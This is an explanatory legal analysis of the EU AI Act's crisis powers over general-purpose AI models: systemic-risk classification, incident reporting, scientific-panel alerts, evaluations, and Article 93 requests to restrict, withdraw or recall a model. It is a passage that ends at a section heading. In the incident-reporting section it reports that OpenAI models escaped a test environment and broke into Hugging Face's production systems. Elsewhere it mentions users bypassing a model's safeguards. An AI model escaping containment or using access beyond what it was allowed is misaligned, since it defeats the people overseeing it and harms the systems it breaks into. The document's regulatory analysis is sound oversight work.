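# EU powers to restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose AI models in a crisis

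## What the EU can act against and who decides

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce that part since 2 August 2026. If one of these models proved dangerous, the Commission could request that the company behind it reduce the danger, limit the model's supply in the EU, or take it off the market. EU law also contains separate powers over the applications that people use and over the largest online platforms. Which power fits an emergency, and who may use it, depends on a few definitions. Most are clear enough, but the definitions of withdrawal and recall cover only applications and are hard to apply to models.

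### Models and systems

OpenAI's GPT-5 is a model, the trained software that turns a prompt into text or code, while ChatGPT is a system, a finished application with a model inside it. OpenAI can also sell access to the model to other companies, which put it inside their own products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, lists GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as general-purpose models.

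Article 3 of the Act defines these terms more abstractly. A general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream applications. An AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as content, recommendations or decisions. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act in July 2026, and *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the text with those changes marked.

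If OpenAI had to take GPT-5 off the EU market in an emergency, every product there that runs on it would need a different model. An order against ChatGPT alone would leave GPT-5 on sale to everyone else. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that puts its own model into its own chatbot has to follow both the rules for models and the rules for AI systems.

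Those guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission interprets the Act. They include a rough test for whether a model is general-purpose, based partly on training compute, the number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train it. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset takes about that much compute. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even at 10²⁴ FLOP, because it can do only one kind of task.

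The provider of a model or system is responsible for it. The provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. If a start-up builds a tutoring app on GPT-5, the start-up is the provider of the app and OpenAI remains the provider of the model. But if the start-up modifies the model enough to significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the European Commission treats the start-up as the provider of a new model. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a modification is this significant if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The law firm DLA Piper doubts that this rule catches every case, because its lawyers have seen fine-tuning with far less compute change a model's capabilities quickly. So in some cases it may be unclear which of two companies should receive an order.

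### When a model poses systemic risk

The Act's safety duties apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 3 defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale to the products built on those models. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to areas such as public health, security or fundamental rights.

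A model can enter this class because of the amount of compute used to train it. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for generality, has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Since companies plan their computing budgets in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before the main training run starts, and accepts an error of up to 30 percent.

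The provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because in the Commission's view safeguards are part of managing the systemic risks that the model still poses. A better argument would be that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission does not tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of capability, so a model that crossed 10²⁵ FLOP some time ago might no longer qualify.

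The Commission can also designate a model, whatever its compute, if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The provider can ask for a reassessment only after six months and only with new reasons.

In a crisis, the compute presumption is much more convenient than designation because it applies as soon as a model meets the condition, without anyone having to make a decision. A smaller model that turned out to be unexpectedly dangerous would first need to be designated, and the safety duties would begin only when the Commission informed the provider. Article 52, which governs designation, sets no deadline for that decision. Such a model is plausible, since the Commission itself calls training compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

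Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their infrastructure against cyberattack. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

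### When a model is on the market

The Act defines "making available on the market" as any supply of a model or system for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if it is free. The first such supply is "placing on the market". This happens only once, but a provider may go on making a model available for years, and an order to restrict the model concerns this continuing supply.

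The European Commission considers a model placed on the EU market when it is first released there through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model, or through a download, a cloud service, a chatbot on a website or a mobile app. This applies wherever the company is based. If a developer outside the EU supplies a model to another company outside the EU, and that company sells an application built on it in the EU, the model is also on the EU market. The developer counts as the model's provider unless it has clearly ruled out use in the EU.

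Under the same guidelines, a model used only internally can also qualify if it is essential to providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. But the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

EU product law developed around physical goods, for which these measures are easy to tell apart. If a toy is dangerous, a restriction limits its sale, a withdrawal stops stock in warehouses from reaching shops, and a recall brings back the toys that families have at home.

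Article 3 adapts two of these ideas to AI. In the text from Osborne Clarke, the defined terms are "withdrawal of an AI system" and "recall of an AI system". Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall means getting a system back to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use, after the provider has made it available to "deployers". A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. (Read literally, this is already awkward for a consumer chatbot, since someone who uses it at home is not a deployer.)

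Article 93 then empowers the Commission to request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Article 3 does not define withdrawing or recalling a model. Its definition of recall for AI systems is hard to apply to models, because deployers use systems, whereas a model's direct customers are often companies that build systems. The meaning of restriction is clearer because, although the term itself is undefined, the definition of "making available" expressly covers models.

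The two definitions are best read as applying to models by analogy. Withdrawal would then mean that the provider stops supplying the model to anyone new, and recall that it also cuts off those who already have it. Otherwise, the two terms would have no clear meaning in Article 93. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question, and the Commission has not used the terms consistently. Its 2025 guidelines describe the power as one of "recalling the model from the market", which conflates withdrawal and recall, while its AI Act help desk page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, lists restriction, withdrawal and recall separately.

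The practical difference between restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model depends on how people access it. If the model runs only on the provider's servers, switching off access in the EU would achieve all three at once. When customers hold their own copies, however, ending supply and disabling existing copies are separate steps.

### The Commission and the bodies around it

The Commission alone supervises and enforces the duties of model providers. It does so through its AI Office, which has no separate legal standing. Under Article 3, any reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 34 people on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The Office first discusses safety practices with providers,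 in what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough.

The AI Board consists of one representative from each member state. It advises and coordinates, as Marcelin notes, but it has no vote on whether the Commission acts against a model.

The scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office and can alert it to a dangerous model. It has 60 members and had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

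Each member state must also have at least one market surveillance authority, a national regulator that checks AI systems on its country's market. These authorities cannot enforce the duties of model providers, and since July 2026 the AI Office has instead been responsible for many applications that a developer builds on its own model. Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but Marcelin reports that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for eight of the 27 countries. The list, in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, marked three of the eight as awaiting a final national decision, and the entries for France and Germany were blank.

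### When the rules began to apply

The Act took effect in stages, and the amendments of July 2026 pushed some of the later stages back.

| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices, such as harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those providers, including fines |
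| 2 August 2027 | Compliance deadline for models on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk AI systems in listed areas, such as border control |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI systems connected with products already under EU safety law |

Between August 2025 and August 2026, model providers had duties that the Commission could not yet enforce, though it could already decide which models posed systemic risk. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office would assume good faith during that year if a company that had signed the code of practice did not immediately carry out every commitment.

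DLA Piper points out that the extra time for older models does not cover a model that was nearly ready but not yet available on 2 August 2025. It also does not cover a new model that another company makes by substantially modifying an old one.

In another respect, the extension may be wider. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main training run starts as part of that model's lifecycle, and applies the 2027 deadline to all of it. On this reading, a provider that kept improving a model from early 2025 could release the result in 2026 and still have until August 2027 to comply, but a model from a new training run would not get the extra time. Article 111, which grants the extension, concerns the provider's obligations and does not mention the Commission's power to request measures. It is therefore debatable whether the Commission could have an older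 model withdrawn before the deadline, at least where the reason is a danger rather than a missed obligation.

### The powers

Five powers could stop or limit a dangerous model or application:

- Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission to request that a provider comply with its duties, mitigate a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Article 5(3) of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a procedural regulation of July 2026, allows the Commission to order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine.
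- Articles 75 to 75d of the AI Act give the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over many applications that developers build on their own models, and over AI systems within the largest online platforms and search engines.
- Articles 79 and 81 allow a national authority to order an AI system off its own market, and contain a safeguard procedure that can extend the order to the rest of the EU.
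- The crisis response mechanism of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online intermediaries, allows the Commission to require action from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users, if a board of national regulators recommends it.

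## How warnings and evidence reach the Commission

Warnings about a dangerous model may reach the Commission from the model's provider, the scientific panel or a company that has built a product on the model. Before acting, the Commission will usually also want evidence that only the provider can supply. EU rules set deadlines for some of these warnings but hardly any for gathering evidence, and the Commission mostly decides how quickly to do that.

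### Incident reports from providers

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". *Article 55*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act, is no more precise than that. The voluntary code of practice is. In its safety and security chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the deadline for a first report depends on the type of harm:

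| Harm to which the model contributed | First report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

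The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved in the harm, or reasonably suspects that the model caused it. If a chatbot helps someone make a poison that kills people in March, but the provider only discovers the conversation in May, the ten days for reporting deaths start in May. The deadlines don't depend on the scale of the harm, so a provider has the same ten days to report a thousand deaths as one, unless the attack also disrupts something like a power grid.

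The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved, and what the provider has done or plans to do about it. The provider can submit an analysis of the root cause later. It sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The AI Office should therefore learn of an incident quickly, but it may not learn the cause for months. The chapter also excuses late first reports "in exceptional circumstances", which might well include a large emergency.

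A provider that has not signed the code, such as Meta, must still report without undue delay, but no fixed number of days applies to it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers can show compliance by other appropriate methods. If the Commission accused such a provider of delay, it would probably use the code's deadlines as a benchmark, and the provider could answer that its own schedule was reasonable. A signatory could say the same, since its legal duty also comes from Article 55, but it would have more to explain because it had committed to the code's deadlines.

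The Commission has offered little other guidance on timing. Its draft guidance on serious incidents applies only to high-risk AI systems, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. In November 2025 it published a reporting template for models with systemic risk, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, but this is mainly a form for the information the code already requires.

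It is also not always clear what a provider has to report. The Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code's list includes cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition does not mention.

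If hackers stole the weights of a non-signatory's model (the numbers that encode what it learned in training) but had not yet used them, the provider could argue that it had nothing to report. The Commission might reply that the theft was itself serious harm to property. Even a signatory might try the provider's argument, because the chapter's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over competing interpretations.

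A real case arose in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). OpenAI also told the AI Office, as Herbosch (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. (Article 55 does not require providers to inform the Parliament.)

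Herbosch, who sits on the scientific panel, considers that incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. The definition requires actual harm. If engineers had stopped the models before they reached Hugging Face, the escape would have been what the code calls a near miss. The code sets no separate deadline for reporting near misses, although they would give the Commission the most time to act.

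Providers may also hesitate to report because they fear a fine. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal, leaves open whether this will hold in practice.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

The scientific panel can send the AI Office a formal warning called a qualified alert. Under *Article 90* of the AI Act, the panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. An alert about classification could prompt the Commission to designate a smaller model that is not yet subject to the safety duties.

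The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's working rules. Members may start preparing an alert at any time, but issuing one requires a majority of the whole panel. With 60 members, that means 31 votes, so not voting has the same effect as voting against. The panel's rules of procedure can reduce this effect because they must also cover voting by silence procedure, in which members who do not object in time normally count as agreeing.

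Once the AI Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or move to measures under Article 93. It must inform the AI Board before it launches any of these. It may also close the alert without acting, because the panel can only require it to make a decision. The two weeks start later if the AI Office asks for more information, since the alert does not count as complete until the panel has provided it.

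The panel may need a provider's documents before it can make its case. A rapporteur, a member whom the Commission has put in charge of a task, can ask the AI Office to obtain them if at least a third of the panel (20 people) supports the request. The AI Office has two weeks to process this request as well. If the panel wanted to see documents before voting on an alert, the two periods could add up to four weeks, plus the time the provider had to answer and the time the panel took to vote. Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative might have no rapporteur, so it is unclear whether they could make such a request.

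Members also face a practical obstacle, because an alert on their own initiative would be unpaid work on top of their jobs. Most work in academia, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, and members are paid only for tasks that the AI Office has requested.

The Commission can use the panel's expertise without waiting for an alert. For example, panel members contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

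### Complaints from companies that use a model

Companies that build products on someone else's model may be the first outsiders to notice a problem with the model. Article 89 gives these "downstream providers" the right to complain to the Commission if they believe the model's provider has broken its duties under the Act.

The Commission opened a complaints channel for downstream providers on 31 July 2026, two days before its enforcement powers began. The complainant fills in a form, explains why it qualifies as a downstream provider, and supplies enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) provides for a reference number and confidential handling, but sets no deadline for the Commission to reply or act. Complainants must also identify themselves, which may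 put off a start-up whose whole business depends on the model.

Members of the public cannot use this channel. The Commission's general complaints form, the *AI Act complaints tool*, covers AI systems under the AI Office's control and excludes breaches of model providers' duties. People with professional ties to a provider, such as its employees, have a separate whistleblower tool, which allows anonymous reports. In a crisis, these reports could well be the quickest source of evidence, because an employee can write to the AI Office while the company is still deciding whether an event counts as a serious incident.

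### Requests for information

After a warning, the Commission will normally ask the provider for information. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's text, allows it to request the documentation that the provider must already keep and any other information needed to assess the provider's compliance with the Act.

Before the Commission formally requests information under Article 91, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, but it does not have to. The request states its legal basis and purpose, specifies the information required and sets a deadline. Article 91 contains no minimum or maximum period, so the Commission could ask for a log file by the next day. It does not have to consult the AI Board first. A provider that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine.

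How soon a provider can give a useful answer depends partly on what it has already written down. Signatories of the code routinely report their risk assessments and safety measures to the AI Office. They also keep detailed descriptions of each model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards ready for the Office to request. But they need not gather other records, such as those of key decisions about risk, in one place until the Office asks for them.

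Very broad requests can slow the Commission down, because it has to read the material it receives. The law firm Orrick (2024) notes that in competition cases a request for "any additional information" can produce hundreds of thousands of documents, including drafts.

Live data may be a better tool in fast-moving situations. The European Commission's procedural regulation of July 2026 provides for providers to share information in real time or close to it, for instance through an API, and lets the Commission define how and for how long. In principle, the Commission could follow a suspicious pattern of use as it develops instead of waiting for a written answer.

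Article 91 lets the Commission send a company questions, but Orrick observes that the AI Act gives it no direct power to interview staff, take statements or inspect premises when it investigates a model. The Commission has such powers under the DSA and in competition law. Their absence would matter in an emergency if the only engineer who understood the failure had written nothing down, because the Commission could not compel that engineer to answer questions.

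### Evaluations of a model

Documents may not settle whether a model is dangerous, especially if the provider has never tested for the danger in question. The Commission can then evaluate the model itself. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's text, allows this on two grounds:

- to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, where the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient
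- to investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model with systemic risk, in particular after a qualified alert from the panel

In an emergency, the systemic-risk ground is faster because the Commission does not first have to request information and find it insufficient. It does not need an alert either, since the words "in particular" make an alert a typical reason for such an evaluation but not a condition for it. However, this ground covers only models that already count as posing systemic risk. For any other model, the Commission would first have to request information or designate the model as posing systemic risk.

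On either ground, the AI Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates, but Article 92 sets no period for the consultation. The Board held only its tenth meeting on 18 November 2026, more than two years after the Act entered into force (European Commission, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*, 2026). Waiting for the next regular meeting could therefore take weeks or even months. But Article 92 does not require a meeting, so a written consultation with a deadline of a day or two would seem to be enough. It is less clear whether a court would accept such a consultation if the Board had no real chance to respond.

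The AI Office may also hold a structured dialogue about the provider's internal testing and safeguards before it requests access to the model. This dialogue is optional too, and it has no time limit.

The Commission then adopts a decision requesting access. The decision must state the purpose and reasons for the request, the time limit, and the technical means by which the provider must give access. It can also set a minimum speed and capacity, so that a provider cannot comply by offering a connection too slow for serious testing.

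Article 2 of the European Commission's procedural regulation allows the Commission to request access to the source code, the weights, and the infrastructure that hosts the model, as well as the ability to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction. The access can match or exceed what the provider's own employees have, as long as it is appropriate to the aims of the evaluation.

The evidence evaluators can gather depends on the kind of access they have. Through an ordinary API, they can send prompts and read the answers, as a paying customer does. With the weights, they could in principle study the model's internal workings or modify it to see what it can do without its safeguards. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' work, because the provider could otherwise see which dangers they were testing for.

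Deeper access may take longer to arrange, because the decision would have to settle whether evaluators receive a copy of the weights or work with them on the provider's own computers. I expect providers to resist handing over copies, with good reason, since a leaked copy of a dangerous model would itself be dangerous.

Lighter forms of access have also proved difficult to obtain. In July 2026, The Next Web reported that the AI Office and its external evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission had no power to enforce access requests at the time. Since August, it has been able to fine providers that fail to give access, but it still cannot begin an evaluation without the provider's cooperation.

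Neither Article 92 nor the procedural regulation limits how long the evaluation itself may take. Its length will depend largely on the AI Office's small evaluation team, which, The Next Web notes, has to cover several companies and dangers as different as biological attacks and large-scale manipulation.

### Choosing outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. Finding them after a crisis began could easily become the slowest step, so the procedural regulation provides some shortcuts.

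The standard route is an open call, in which experts apply and the Commission chooses among them using published criteria. The Commission can also use a call to build a standing list in advance, then pick people from it without another selection procedure. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, even if they are not on the list. It can also hire evaluators under the EU's procurement rules, which may suit a large testing contract better than an emergency.

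If there is no standing list, appointing panel members directly is probably the quickest option, because the Commission has already vetted them and they have signed confidentiality declarations. The Commission must still check whether an evaluation would compromise a member's current work for the panel and, if so, reassign that work. Panel members also have other jobs, and 60 people with varied expertise may include only a few who can test, for example, a model's ability to attack a power grid.

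The Commission must check every outside expert's information security, any ownership, management or staff they share with AI providers, and any contracts they have had with a provider over at least the previous 12 months. These checks are sensible but could be awkward to apply, because people with experience of testing the most advanced models have often gained it by working with the companies that make them. Under the regulation, the Commission must take such contracts into account, but they do not automatically disqualify an expert.

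A provider can object in writing to an expert, but the objection does not suspend the evaluation. The Commission may end the expert's appointment on this basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the legal criteria.

### Fixed and open-ended steps

The fixed deadlines fall almost entirely on the warnings:

| Step | Time limit |
| --- | --- |
| First incident report by a signatory of the code | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
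| First incident report by another provider | "Without undue delay" |
| AI Office's decision on a panel alert | 2 weeks from a complete alert |
| AI Office's decision on a panel request for information | 2 weeks from a complete request |
| Commission's response to a downstream provider's complaint | None |
| Structured dialogue with the provider | None, but optional |
| Provider's answer to an information request | Set by the Commission |
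| Consultation of the AI Board before an evaluation | None |
| Appointment of outside experts | None |
| Provider's grant of access to a model | Set by the Commission |
| The evaluation | None |

If the Commission sets the deadline, it must weigh the provider's ability to exercise its right to be heard against the need for a quick investigation. A very short deadline is therefore easier to defend when the danger is urgent and the request is narrow. The period begins on the next working day, so it starts on Monday if the Commission sends the request on a Friday evening.

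The provider can ask for more time, but must do so before the deadline and give reasons. The Commission then considers whether the reasons are convincing and whether an extension would harm the investigation. In an emergency, it could usually refuse solely because an extension would harm the investigation.

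## Article 93 of the AI Act: mitigation, restriction, withdrawal and recall

Once the Commission has evidence that a model is dangerous, Article 93 is its main tool for getting the provider to do something about it. *Article 93*, in the European Commission's text, allows the Commission to request three kinds of measures "where necessary and appropriate":

- (a) measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 of the Act
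- (b) mitigation measures, where an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level
- (c) restricting the supply of the model, withdrawing it or recalling it

The rest of the article concerns talks with the provider. The article sets no deadline for complying and does not explain how a measure ends. The Commission must consult the AI Board before an evaluation, but not before requiring one of these measures. Under Article 88, as published on the legislation website SpringLex, national market surveillance authorities can ask the Commission to use the power when they need help with their own work, but they cannot require it to do so.

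### Compliance with Articles 53 and 54

Clause (a) covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 54, which are mostly paperwork. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 54 requires most non-EU providers to appoint a representative in the EU. If a provider has not written the documentation, the Commission can request that it do so.

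Clause (a) leaves out Article 55, which contains the safety duties for models with systemic risk. If a provider released such a model without assessing whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, the Commission could fine the provider for breaching Article 55, but it could not use clause (a) to request the missing assessment.

The Commission might try to get around this through Article 53(3), which obliges providers to cooperate with it. Clause (a) covers all of Article 53, so the Commission could argue that a provider that refuses to assess an obvious danger is failing to cooperate. This argument seems strained, because it would let the Commission request almost any safety measure under clause (a) and would make the evaluation that clause (b) requires pointless.

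### Mitigation after an evaluation

Clause (b) requires the Commission to evaluate the model before requesting mitigation. The Act does not define "serious and substantiated concern". A concern is less than proof that harm will occur, but "substantiated" suggests that the Commission needs test results or similar evidence that it can show to the provider and, if necessary, a court. Repeated tests in which the model produced working instructions for making a pathogen would probably be enough, but a news report that a rival's similar model had done so probably would not.

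The clause does not list possible mitigation measures either, but a US case provides an example. In June 2026 the US government objected that users could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, and ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of legal powers to halt AI, recounts that Anthropic responded by training a classifier (a filter that screens what users ask for) to block the bypass. The Commission could request a similar filter, or better protection for a model's weights, under clause (b).

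If clause (c) does not require an evaluation, the Commission could request a complete withdrawal sooner than it could request a filter, because evaluations have no overall time limit.

### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

Restriction is the most flexible measure in clause (c) because it can leave a model partly available. According to Perez, in June 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, and gave the public Fable 5, the same model behind classifiers. The Commission could request a similar division if a model was too dangerous for general release but useful to people who defend computer networks.

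The Commission might also use a restriction to get mitigation without an evaluation, by requesting that the provider stop supplying the model in the EU unless it adds a particular filter. The provider could object that this evades the condition in clause (b). The Commission's best answer would be that if it can request that a provider withdraw a model from the market, it can also request a milder measure.

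Article 93 does not specify when a withdrawn model may return. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia and found only seven with binding requirements for stopping AI. None of the forty fully specified when operation could resume. In the American case, Anthropic restored access in stages over about two and a half weeks. In the EU, a provider would have to persuade the Commission to lift or narrow its request, or challenge it in court.

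### Does clause (c) require an evaluation or an infringement?

The wording of Article 93 favours the Commission, because clause (b) contains an explicit condition and clause (c) contains none. This does not look like a last-minute slip, because a February 2024 draft, reproduced in *Power to Request Measures*, already had the same three clauses with no condition in the last one. The final version tidied the wording of clause (b) but did not change clause (c).

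Some commentators nevertheless describe the power more narrowly. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists restriction, withdrawal and recall among the measures available once an authority has identified an infringement. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the AI Office's powers as escalating from information requests to evaluations to measures, and ties the measures to "noncompliance or serious systemic risk". Both descriptions are brief, and neither explains why such a condition would apply to clause (c).

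A better argument for the narrow view comes from the Act's preamble. *Recital 164*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, provides that compliance with model providers' obligations "should be enforceable" through requests, including requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If Article 93 exists to enforce obligations, a provider that has met all of them could argue that there is nothing to enforce. It could add that it would be strange for the law to require an evaluation before a request for mitigation, such as a filter, but not before a request to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

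But a recital can only help to interpret an article, so it cannot add a condition that the article lacks. This recital does not mention an evaluation as a condition for withdrawal anyway. The European Commission's procedural regulation allows the Commission to use its powers over model providers before opening proceedings that could lead to a fine, and its preamble expressly includes requesting measures among those powers. So, at least in its own view, the Commission does not need a formal finding of infringement before it requests measures. A court might still expect it to have good reason to suspect an infringement.

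Clause (c) probably requires neither an evaluation nor an infringement, but the words "necessary and appropriate" still give the provider considerable protection. The Commission would have to explain why the danger justified a withdrawal and why a restriction would not be enough, which is hard to do without solid evidence, for example from an incident report or the provider's own tests. The Commission also presents the power as a last resort. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 that it could take models off the market "in extreme cases and where necessary", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

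The dispute may not matter much for the most advanced models, because the provider of a model dangerous enough to withdraw has quite possibly also breached Article 55 by failing to assess or mitigate the risk. The dispute matters more for a smaller model that the Commission has not designated, or an older one whose provider still has until August 2027 to comply, because the provider may not be in breach of anything.

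If clause (c) required an infringement, the Commission might have to designate the smaller model and wait for its provider to break a safety duty, and it might be unable to act against the older model until the deadline passed.

### Does a "request" bind the provider?

In ordinary English a request can be refused, so Article 93's use of the word "request" could mean that providers are free to refuse a measure. The structure of the Act gives this reading some support. Articles 91 and 92 expressly oblige providers to supply information and give access to their models, but Article 93 does not expressly oblige them to carry out a measure. It also does not require the Commission to request measures by "decision", the type of EU act that binds the company it addresses, although it uses that word for commitments.

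During the negotiations on the 2026 amendments to the Act, a draft from the member states distinguished a "simple request" for information from a decision. According to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, a provider would not have had to answer a simple request, but could have been fined for answering with distorted data.

Under Article 101, in the European Commission's text, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently "failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93". Such a fine would make little sense if compliance were optional. A commentary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Future of Life Institute's website about the Act, also derives a duty to comply from the general duty to cooperate in Article 53(3). Together with the word "enforceable" in Recital 164, these points make the case that requests are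 binding much stronger than the case against.

The European Commission's help desk page refers to "requiring" mitigation but "requesting" a restriction, withdrawal or recall. This is probably loose wording, since Article 101 applies to both.

If a request is binding, the provider can challenge it before the EU courts without waiting for a fine. Bringing a case does not suspend the request, so the provider would have to comply in the meantime unless the court suspended it.

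The Commission cannot restrict, withdraw or recall a model itself, and Article 93 does not allow it to direct a cloud company or an app store to cut off access. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that authorities must in some circumstances "ensure" that an AI system leaves the market, which can include asking third parties to restrict access to APIs, but Article 93 only covers requests to the model's provider. If the provider refuses, the Commission's remedy under Articles 93 and 101 is a fine.

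### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider. This is a formal step under Article 93, separate from the Office's routine technical compliance dialogues. The Office can skip the structured dialogue in an emergency or end it after a day, as it can with the dialogues before an information request or an evaluation.

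If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers during the dialogue to mitigate a systemic risk at EU level, the Commission may adopt a decision that makes the offer binding and declares that there are "no further grounds for action". For example, a provider might offer to add a filter within a week and to keep the model's most dangerous capabilities behind identity checks. The Commission can also reject the offer and request a measure instead.

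Christoph compares this with EU competition law, in which a company can end an investigation by offering to change its behaviour, without a finding that it broke the law. In a crisis, a commitment could spare the provider such a finding. It could also get the Commission a filter without first completing an evaluation, because the condition in clause (b) applies to requests and not to commitments.

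Under Article 93, the Commission can make a provider's promise to fix a problem binding only if it has already classified the provider's model as posing systemic risk. Other providers can still make such promises, but not binding ones under this article.

It is also surprisingly unclear what happens if a provider breaks a binding commitment. Article 101 lists four grounds for a fine:

- infringing the relevant provisions of the Act
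- failing to answer an information request properly
- failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
- failing to give access for an evaluation

The provider offers a commitment, so it does not easily count as a measure that the Commission requested. EU competition law avoids this problem by making the breach of a binding commitment a separate ground for a fine. To fine a provider for breaking a commitment under the AI Act, the Commission would probably have to show that the provider had also breached Article 55 or its duty to cooperate. Alternatively, it could request a measure and fine the provider for not complying.

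The procedural regulation addresses part of the problem by letting the Commission reopen closed proceedings that could have led to a fine. The Commission can do this when a provider does not respect its commitments, when measures prove ineffective, or when the closure rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. It can also do so if the systemic risk changes significantly, for instance because users discover a new way to bypass a filter. If a downstream provider's complaint started the proceedings, the Commission must let the complainant give its views before closing them.

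### The right to be heard

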